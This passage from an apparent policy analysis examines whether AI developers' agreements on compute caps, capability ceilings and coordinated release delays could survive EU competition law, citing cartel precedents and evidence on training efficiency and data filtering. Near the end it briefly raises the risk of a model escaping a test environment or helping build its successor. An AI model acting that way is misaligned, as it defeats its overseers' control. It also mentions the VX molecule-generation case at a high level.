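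There are two explanations for the recent improvement. A pseudonymous forum user, gw, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and a great deal of unused compute at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). If so, a cap might have blocked much of the improvement. But a METR employee, speaking personally, said that more efficient use of compute seemed to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes this remark, and also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. If efficiency is the main cause, a cap set in early 2026 would have loosened much faster than the historical estimates suggest.

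OpenAI's record is more useful as evidence of what developers can do without better pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's products changed considerably in that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

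Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same thing outside OpenAI. Ivanov estimated how much 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 improved when their pretraining loss was held equal. They gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Improvements outside pretraining therefore produced gains at about 52% of the normal rate, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, it's good evidence that developers who stopped improving their pretraining would still have a lot to compete on.

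The evidence would help developers less if their cap also covered post-training. Developers have put increasing compute into reinforcement learning, so some of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may have needed compute that such a cap would count.

Safety researchers see the same flexibility as a weakness. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for why loss broke sharply from its earlier trend when two indices of capability did not, which is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. If loss and capability can diverge like this, limiting pretraining is an imprecise way to limit what models can do. Anthropic raised a related concern in a reply to OpenAI on 4 December, warning, according to Lorica, that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of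 reinforcement learning, which is hard to align with human intentions in its own ways, and to use the time to find better training methods. Both effects would count in the agreement's favour under the fourth condition but would make it harder to prove, under the first, that the cap made anyone safer.

OpenAI suggested limiting loss rather than compute. A developer couldn't get past a loss limit with a better algorithm, so such a limit would remove more of the rivalry in pretraining than a compute cap does. Developers would still benefit from reaching the same loss more cheaply.

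Whether these limits amount to an agreement also depends on how the labs adopt them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes each lab individually adopting "common limits" and promising not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit that a lab chooses independently is not an agreement. But Altman has said that OpenAI hopes the field can agree on common limits, and Anthropic replied to OpenAI's data by publishing its own loss curve. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. If several labs then settled on the same limit, a competition authority would find it hard to believe that each had chosen it independently.

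### Do better algorithms need bigger experiments?

Opponents of an exemption could argue that a cap on compute would also end competition in algorithms. Researchers find and test new methods by training models, and some methods show a benefit only in very large training runs. If most methods are like this, a cap would stop most algorithmic progress and be much closer to a pause than it appears.

There is good evidence for part of this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older neural networks with transformers, the design behind today's language models. In its experiments, the advantage of transformers grew with compute, and the switch to them accounted for most of the efficiency gains the study could explain. Small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that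 many past improvements in pretraining helped more in larger runs.

Patel and Han suggest one reason is that new model designs mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training from breaking down as models and computer clusters grew. Developers under a cap would have little use for a method that mainly helps at ten times the permitted size.

But the argument depends on where the parties set the cap. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, they could still test any method that doesn't need a larger run. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prevented the leading labs from learning most of what they have learned about large models since GPT-4. The argument is therefore a serious objection to a cap at MIRI's level and a weaker one to a cap near the size of today's largest runs.

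The effect on competition also depends on whether the cap applies to each training run or to a developer's total computing capacity. With the compute for one run of 10^27 FLOP, a developer can do 1,000 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. A limit on individual runs allows all of these experiments and may free up chips for them. A limit on total capacity forces the developer to choose between using compute for experiments and using it for its next product.

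The evidence on training data points in the opposite direction from the evidence on algorithms. The largest gains Patel and Han measured came from better data, and the runs were tiny. They also mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could discover many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. A developer could do this without exceeding any plausible cap.

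AI may reduce the need for large experiments more generally. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without compute becoming a bottleneck. This counts against the view that progress stops when compute stops growing, but Davidson thinks a bottleneck could still appear later. The companies were also adding compute throughout this period, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if they had to stop adding it.

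On balance, a cap on individual runs near the current frontier would weaken competition to develop better algorithms but not end it. The parties would have to prove this, and could do so by listing their most valuable recent methods and the size of the experiments that produced them. If most of those methods came from runs well below the cap, the parties' case would be strong.

### Equal and proportional caps

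A uniform cap gives every party the same limit, while a proportional cap ties each party's limit to its present size. The choice between them can affect whether smaller developers remain a threat to larger ones.

Suppose developer A trains its models with 10^27 FLOP and developer C with 10^26. Under a uniform cap of 10^27, A can't increase its training compute, but C can increase its own tenfold. If C raises the money, it can match A's compute and then compete with it on methods alone. A uniform cap therefore tends to narrow the gap between the parties, which usually makes them compete harder.

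Under a proportional cap that holds each party at its present level, C will have a tenth of A's compute for as long as the agreement lasts. C can overtake A only by becoming more than ten times as efficient as A. Even if C's methods improve fourfold a year and A's threefold, C will take eight years to draw level. If the parties instead agree on a common growth rate, such as 50% a year, A will still have ten times as much compute as C.

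Competition authorities have long treated quotas based on past market shares as a typical feature of cartels, since they leave members little to gain by winning customers from each other. Compute quotas would be slightly less harmful, because C could still win customers with better methods or lower prices. But they would stop the smaller parties from increasing their training compute, which has been the most important way to grow in AI. They would also have no obvious safety benefit, since it is hard to explain why a run of 10^27 FLOP would be safe enough for A but not for C.

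Leaders might nevertheless insist on a proportional cap, because a uniform one would leave them with expensive chips that they couldn't use for larger runs while their rivals caught up. That is a fair commercial reason to refuse a uniform cap, but it would not persuade an authority that competition survives under a proportional one.

A uniform limit on individual training runs doesn't make the parties equal. A rich developer can do 20 runs at the limit and release the best result, while a poorer developer can afford only one. This inequality hardly matters under the fourth condition, because the agreement didn't create it.

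### Agreed cuts in capacity

Agreements to limit capacity have come up before in EU competition law, mostly in declining industries. In 1984, in *Synthetic Fibres* (84/380/EEC), the Commission exempted an agreement among the main European producers to close some of their plants. They had far more capacity than they could use, and each was reluctant to close plants while its rivals kept theirs open. In 1994, in *Stichting Baksteen* (94/296/EC), the Commission exempted a plan by most of the Dutch brick industry to close surplus brickworks, with the remaining producers helping to pay for the closures.

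The Commission thought competition would survive in both industries. The producers had agreed only on how much capacity to remove, which was one element of their competitive position. Each still decided for itself how much to make in its remaining plants, what to charge and whom to supply. They also faced outside competitors, including foreign producers, and the agreements were temporary.

Developers could argue much the same about a uniform compute cap. Compute is one input, each party would decide how to use its allowance, and Chinese developers could provide outside competition, as the foreign producers did. Both decisions also support the case against proportional caps. The fibre producers' 1978 agreement had shared out sales among them, and the brickmakers had originally planned production quotas. The Commission objected to these features and exempted later versions without them.

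*BIDS* (C-209/07), the Irish beef case in which the Court of Justice found a restriction by object, is less favourable to a cap. The processors who stayed in business were to compensate those who left by paying a levy of €2 for each animal they slaughtered, up to their usual number, and €11 for each additional animal. The Court objected that the higher levy would discourage processors from growing. A proportional compute cap would be more restrictive than the levy because it would forbid growth.

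The Court left the question of an exemption to the Irish courts, but the processors abandoned their claim to one in 2011 before any court had decided it. *BIDS* therefore doesn't establish whether such a plan can satisfy the fourth condition. The Commission's two decisions accepting that such plans can satisfy it date from the old notification system, and a national court today might be stricter.

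The fibre and brick agreements are a poor comparison for a compute cap because those producers closed plants they didn't need and could supply their customers just as well from the plants that remained. AI developers use all the compute they can get, and a cap would take away something that makes their products better. The older agreements also didn't restrict research, but a compute cap does so directly, even if it leaves part of it open. Developers therefore couldn't rely on these cases to show that competition in innovation would survive. They would need the evidence about algorithms, data and post-training for that, or would have to persuade a court that competition on another important parameter, such as price, is enough.

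The effect of a compute cap would also grow with time, whereas closing a brickworks removes a fixed amount of capacity. If developers would otherwise have quadrupled their training compute every year, a fixed cap would leave them with a quarter of that compute after one year and one sixty-fourth after three. A cap that clearly leaves enough competition when the parties sign it could therefore fail the fourth condition later, even if its terms stay the same. An expiry date would limit this risk, and so would raising the cap each year by the same factor for everyone, as long as all the parties start with the same cap.

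## Capability ceilings and agreed release dates

A developer can still get ahead under a compute cap by finding better methods, but not under a capability ceiling, which limits what a model can do however it was built. The closest precedent is *Car Emissions* (AT.40178), the 2021 case in which Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they were able to do so.

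### What the carmakers agreed

The three companies used selective catalytic reduction, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but then the driver has to refill more often or the car needs a bigger tank.

On 25 June 2009 the companies agreed on small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), its official summary in Polish. They assumed a car used 0.8 to 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 km, which for most manufacturers meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres. They also told each other how much AdBlue their models used, and signalled that they wouldn't try to do better than the emission standards. This went on until 1 October 2014, when they accepted that they couldn't agree on a uniform tank.

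The carmakers never built the small tanks. Their tanks stayed much larger, and BMW put two in most of its vehicles, according to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*. This was no defence because the Commission found a restriction by object. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that such an infringement doesn't depend on whether the firms carry out their agreement. AI developers who agreed on a ceiling and then ignored it could be in the same position.

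The Commission reasoned that the Treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, and that each company had removed its rivals' uncertainty about whether it would clean emissions more than the law required, as IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reports. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, added that buyers had lost the chance to choose less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The Commission didn't examine whether the cars met the emission standards, so the companies could break competition law even if every car they sold met them. It dropped a similar charge about filters for petrol cars because it had too little evidence.

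The fines were large for an agreement that had nothing to do with prices. The Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of the affected cars, multiplied it by the 5.27 years the cartel lasted, and added another 16% of those sales as a deterrent, for a total of almost exactly one year's sales. It then deducted 20% because it had never before fined a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and 10% because the companies settled. Volkswagen received a further 45% reduction for cooperating and paid €502 million, while BMW paid €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel.

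At the same percentages, a two-year ceiling on AI models would expose each signatory to a fine of 48% of a year's sales of the affected models. The legal maximum is 10% of a company's turnover, so a company that sells little else would pay far less than that. The discount for novelty would also be hard to get a second time.

The official summary contains no analysis of Article 101(3). The companies had admitted the infringement, so the case didn't test whether a ceiling of this kind could be exempted. The fourth condition would probably not have been their main problem, since they still competed on price, design and performance, and other carmakers remained outside the agreement. They would have found it harder to show that dirtier exhaust benefited the public, although smaller tanks did save some weight and fuel. Developers who agreed on a general capability ceiling could point to a much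 more serious public benefit, but they would be giving up their main form of competition.

In a similar case after *Car Emissions*, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles. It said they aimed to stop buyers from considering recycling information, which could reduce the pressure on manufacturers to exceed the legal requirements (Paulic, in *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*). AI developers should therefore be wary of agreeing not to advertise their safety results.

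### The cooperation that the Commission accepted

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), expresses the department's view and is not a formal decision. The AI equivalents in the table are illustrations.

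| What the carmakers did together | Why the department accepted it | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up for its own cars | Monitoring software that each developer adapts to its own models |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop other technologies | Joint research on one way of supervising AI agents |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit | A common format for test results |
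| Wrote minimum requirements for parts | Each could demand more | Minimum tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could make one product for all the cars | Common security standards for companies that host models |
| Discussed warnings to refill | Buyers don't seem to choose a car for its warnings | Common warnings before an agent does something irreversible |
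| Discussed a refilling network | Acceptable if they shared only anonymous totals | Estimates of how many outside evaluators the industry needs |
| Prepared a joint position on new laws | Acceptable if they didn't use it to coordinate in the market | Joint lobbying for a legal limit on capability |

The department's main reasons were that the companies stayed free to do more or something different, and that the cooperation didn't seem to make the cleaning systems less effective. The Commission had taken the same view when it opened the formal investigation in 2018, saying that EU rules leave room for technical cooperation to improve quality (Wired-Gov, *EC opens formal investigation into possible collusion*). The companies had also discussed the maximum driving speed at which a convertible's roof could open or close. That is a ceiling on performance, but few people choose a car for this feature,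 and the Commission saw too little sign of harm to pursue it.

### Why a ceiling is worse than a minimum

A minimum standard keeps bad products off the market and leaves companies free to compete over the best ones. A capability ceiling limits competition over the best products and does not keep bad ones off the market. If developers agree that every model must score at least 60 on a safety test, a developer whose model scores 80 can use that score to win customers. If they agree instead that no model may score more than 60 on a capability test, a developer that could reach 80 has nothing to gain from doing so.

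The European Commission draws this distinction in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines. Citing *Car Emissions*, it treats an agreement to limit technology to the legal minimum as a restriction by object. In its safe harbour for sustainability standards, by contrast, firms may bind themselves to a standard as long as each stays free to apply a higher one. The other conditions are that:

- the procedure is transparent and open to all interested competitors;
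- outsiders have no obligation to comply;
- the parties exchange no sensitive information that they don't need for the standard;
- other firms can adopt the standard later;
- either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the parties have at most 20% of the market.

Common minimum tests for AI models could satisfy much of this, if AI safety counts as a sustainability objective. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might develop them. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it would have to let other companies, such as Mistral and Moonshot, take part. The signatories couldn't press outsiders to comply, for example by urging hosting companies to drop models that hadn't passed, because the Commission considers such direct pressure on competitors a restriction by object.

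A limit can be a minimum or a ceiling depending on how one describes it. In the Commission's example, recommended fat levels are likely to become a maximum in practice. The Commission still thinks the recommendation is unlikely to restrict competition, because the manufacturers can keep competing on price, taste and other characteristics, and may compete harder to offer the least fat. A developer might likewise describe a ceiling on dangerous capability as a minimum level of safety that its rivals could try to beat.

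This argument is persuasive only if customers have little use for what the ceiling removes. Hardly any lawful customer wants a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, but nearly every customer wants one that can reason, plan and write software better, even if those abilities also make it more dangerous. A limit on general capability, whatever the developers called it, would therefore cap the quality available to these customers.

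A ceiling's purpose might help it avoid being classified as harmful by nature. Under the Guidelines, an authority has to examine an agreement's effects if the parties show that it mainly pursues a sustainability objective and this creates reasonable doubt that it is harmful by nature. A narrow ceiling might benefit from this rule. The Commission makes an exception for agreements that disguise a limit on output or innovation, and opponents of a general ceiling would say that it imposes such a limit openly.

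### General ceilings and narrow ones

Suppose all the leading developers agree not to release a model that can complete tasks longer than 40 hours of expert work. The most advanced developer reaches the ceiling first and has to stop there. The others catch up until they all sell models of about the same ability. They can still compete on price and speed, but none can win customers with a more capable model.

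Under Section 9.4.4 of the Guidelines, the agreement might still meet the no-elimination condition if price competition stayed vigorous, but the stricter passage in the 2004 Guidelines strongly suggests that it would not. The outcome would therefore depend largely on competition from developers outside the agreement. The signatories would do better to let an independent body raise the ceiling as safety methods improved, because if only they could raise it, they would jointly control when the whole market moved to more capable models.

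A narrow ceiling, such as a limit on cyberattack or weapons design, would leave far more competition. For example, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

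Even with the material removed, Kimi launched only three points behind the best model on Artificial Analysis's general index, so general customers would hardly have noticed the difference. If all the leading developers had agreed to do the same, they would have kept competing on coding, research, price and everything else that the index measures or their customers value. Article 101 didn't apply to Moonshot because it acted alone. Signatories to an agreement would have to explain why they couldn't each do the same independently. They could reasonably answer that a developer that weakens its model on its own may lose security customers to rivals that don't.

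The scores are less encouraging about safety. The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so removing the material reduced the increase by only about a sixth. An agreement to leave out such data would be easy to defend under the fourth condition, but it would limit capability only slightly. To keep the new model's score at 33%, Moonshot would have had to remove much more, which might also have reduced the model's ordinary programming skill.

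### When dangerous skills are also useful

Hacking is a hard case because much of it is programming. To attack a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake and work out what will happen if somebody exploits it. A company that wants to fix its own software needs nearly all of the same skills.

Hacking skill and general ability can still diverge to some extent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Moonshot's earlier model, which used 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser to test how far a model could get in developing an attack. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models, which averaged about 76%, although it was only about three months behind the frontier on general ability. Distillation may be part of the reason, since a model that learns from a rival's answers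 would learn little about attacks the rival refuses to help with. But the next Kimi model improved sharply at hacking despite the missing data, which suggests that much of this skill comes from general improvements.

Dangers that depend on specialised knowledge seem easier to separate from useful capabilities. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models had much less knowledge of biological threats but did as well as before on unrelated tasks. The filtering also held up against later attempts to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of text. If companies agreed to filter such data, most customers would lose almost nothing, though vaccine researchers might miss the removed knowledge.

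Even in weapons design, dangerous capabilities can't always be separated from useful ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed drug-discovery software to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Removing the dangerous ability from such a tool would ruin it for drug research, because both uses depend on predicting which molecules are poisonous.

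The overlap is probably greatest for the ceiling that worries AI companies most, a ban on models that can design and train their successors without human researchers. Although the ban names only one task, that task requires excellent programming, long-term planning and good judgement about experiments, which business customers also pay for. A developer might have to limit its model's general ability to be sure of staying below the ceiling. A court should therefore consider what the ceiling would remove from the products rather than how briefly the parties described it.

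Developers could reduce the overlap by limiting access to a capability instead of the capability itself. They could agree that the version for the general public must refuse to help with attacks, while each remained free to sell the full version to security firms it had checked. That would preserve competition for the customers who most need the capability. Each developer should choose these customers itself or leave the checks to an independent body, because rivals who decided together whom to supply could be accused of dividing up customers.

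### Losing one variant of a product

The European Commission says in its Guidelines that where firms sell a range of differentiated products in the same market, ending competition for one or more variants doesn't necessarily end it in the market. This reasoning suits narrow ceilings well, because models with full hacking skill could be one variant among many. Competition in the market as a whole survives if customers can still choose between several developers' models for nearly everything else.

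The passage applies only if all the variants belong to the same market. Suppose companies that test other firms' computer security would pay 10% more for a model with full hacking skill rather than switch to a weaker one. Models with that skill might then form a separate market, and a ceiling that kept every developer out of that market could eliminate competition in it. The signatories would need evidence that these customers could manage with other models or specialised tools, or would have to allow developers to sell these customers models with full hacking skill.

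Developers might make the same argument for a general ceiling by calling all models above it a single variant. The washing machines phased out under *CECED* made up about a tenth of sales, while models above the ceiling would have no sales when the agreement was signed, so the loss would look even smaller. But AI customers tend to switch to better models soon after release, so within a year or two the ceiling could be excluding the models most of them would have bought.

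Under the same passage, competitors may also decide not to use a polluting technology or an unsustainable ingredient if they continue to compete on the price or quality of the final product. This fits Moonshot's method particularly well, because training data is much like an ingredient. An agreement to leave out instructions for attacks or weapons would restrict what goes into a model, but each developer would still be free to make the model as good as possible.

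### Three ways to delay a release

Agreements on release dates also limit what customers can buy, without restricting development. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 March and developer B finishes a similar one on 1 May. The table shows when customers would get each model.

| Agreement | A releases | B releases | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 March | 1 May | A, by two months |
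| At least 60 days of testing | 30 April | 30 June | A, by two months |
| No release before 1 September | 1 September | 1 September | Neither |
| A's model fails a test, and A waits 90 days | 30 May | 1 May | B, by a month |
| A's model fails a test, and both wait until 30 May | 30 May | 30 May | Neither |

A common minimum testing period does the least harm. Each model reaches customers 60 days late, but new models appear as often as before and in the same order. Each developer can also test for longer, so the period is a minimum standard rather than a ceiling. Still, if the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the models customers use will always be limited to tasks about 30% shorter than the best finished models can handle. An outsider that tests for less time could reach the market first, which would hurt the signatories but help them meet the fourth condition.

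A fixed common release date removes the reward for finishing early. Suppose each month as the only seller of the best model is worth €50 million in profit, and A could finish two months sooner by spending an extra €80 million. Without an agreement, or with a common testing period, A gains €100 million, so the investment is worthwhile. With a common release date, A gains nothing by finishing early, so it does not spend the €80 million.

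A might spend some of it on improving the model by September. Developers would then compete to have the best model on the day instead of the first one on the market, and B could overtake A. This is competition in innovation, and a single common date would probably not eliminate it. A series of common dates, with every developer releasing each March and September, would be more worrying. No signatory could ever gain by moving faster, and customers would no longer benefit from the pressure on developers to release a model once it is finished.

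When a failed test triggers a delay, the effect on competition depends largely on who has to wait. If only the developer that failed has to wait, being first is an advantage only with a safe model, which may even strengthen competition on safety. If everyone has to wait, as under the Alaga and Schuett scheme for pausing training, B loses a month and its lead although it did nothing wrong. A developer that was far behind might also welcome a delay, and could cause one by submitting a model it expected to fail. The agreement could prevent this by delaying only the models that fail.

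### How the law treats an agreed delay

In the research chapter of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission warns that companies may use a research agreement as cover for a cartel. Its examples are agreements to prevent or delay a product's market entry, to coordinate the characteristics of products that the joint research doesn't cover, and to limit improvements to a jointly developed product. A common release date looks very much like an agreement to delay market entry. Developers couldn't avoid the problem by attaching the date to a joint safety project, unless research was the agreement's main purpose and required the delay.

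The Commission is also unsympathetic to rivals who want to avoid a race. In its example, two companies were about to launch a new electronic component, and both expected that only the first to reach the market would earn back its investment. They combined their projects partly to avoid that race, and the Commission treated this as part of the harm to competition. The AI companies' main argument for coordination is also that a race is dangerous, though to the public rather than to their investors. That difference should help them with the first condition, but an opponent could still cite the example against them under the fourth.

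In the pharmaceutical case *Generics (UK)* (2020), the Court of Justice considered settlements in which the owner of a patented drug paid makers of cheaper copies to stay off the market for a time. It held that such a settlement restricts competition by object if the only explanation for the payment is that the companies preferred not to compete. Developers who agreed on a release date wouldn't need to pay each other, because each would benefit from the others' promise to wait. But they could offer another explanation for the delay if it matched the time testers needed. A 60-day testing period fits that explanation much better than a fixed date that applies even to models that have already passed every test.

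Even discussing launch dates carries a risk. In *Car Emissions*, the Commission recorded, among other facts, that the carmakers discussed whether to launch cars that met new emission rules before those rules took effect. AI developers could give their planned dates to an outside evaluator, which would need them to schedule its work, but not to each other.

### Research behind closed doors

During an agreed release delay, developers can keep training new models and use the finished ones themselves. This is an important advantage under the fourth condition compared with a pause. A developer keeps any breakthrough it makes during the delay, and its rivals know they may face a much better model when the delay ends, so they have good reason to keep working.

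But private research is a weaker form of competition than a race to sell. Developers learn much from how customers use a model, and they need the revenue from new models to pay for the next ones. An authority would also have trouble observing the rivalry. It could demand records of training runs and internal test results, but it wouldn't have the usual evidence of customers switching, because customers couldn't buy the unreleased models.

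An agreed release delay could also harm outsiders. An outsider that learns by copying the leaders can catch up with their released models during a training pause, but a release delay would let the leaders keep improving in private while giving it nothing new to copy. After a six-month delay, the signatories could release models two generations better and have a longer lead than before. The agreement might therefore weaken competition from outsiders even if it barely restricted research among its members.

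Delaying releases also does little about dangers that arise inside the companies. It keeps a model away from criminals for a while, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping a test environment or helping to build its successor. So although agreed release dates preserve the most research competition, they are hard to justify by the risk Amodei put first, that AI is speeding up its own development.

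### The American debate about coordinated rollout

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons. The answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) concern only American law, and the Chamber doesn't name the experts it quotes.

Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that official guidance would be useful. Several suggested that companies ask the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion on a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law, while a third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that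 the big developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

The experts disagreed most sharply about whether safety can count at all. One objected that authorities have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh safety against a loss of competition, and that the US Supreme Court's decision on the engineers' bidding ban may forbid them to try. Article 101(3) requires something close to that weighing under its first two conditions, so European developers would have a better chance of having their safety arguments considered. They would still have to show that enough competition remained, and the Americans' practical advice may be more useful to them there. A developer that asked the Commission for informal guidance on a 60-day testing period, with a named evaluator and a list of tests, would give it something definite to assess, whereas a general question about "coordinated rollout"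 would probably get little more than a list of the risks.
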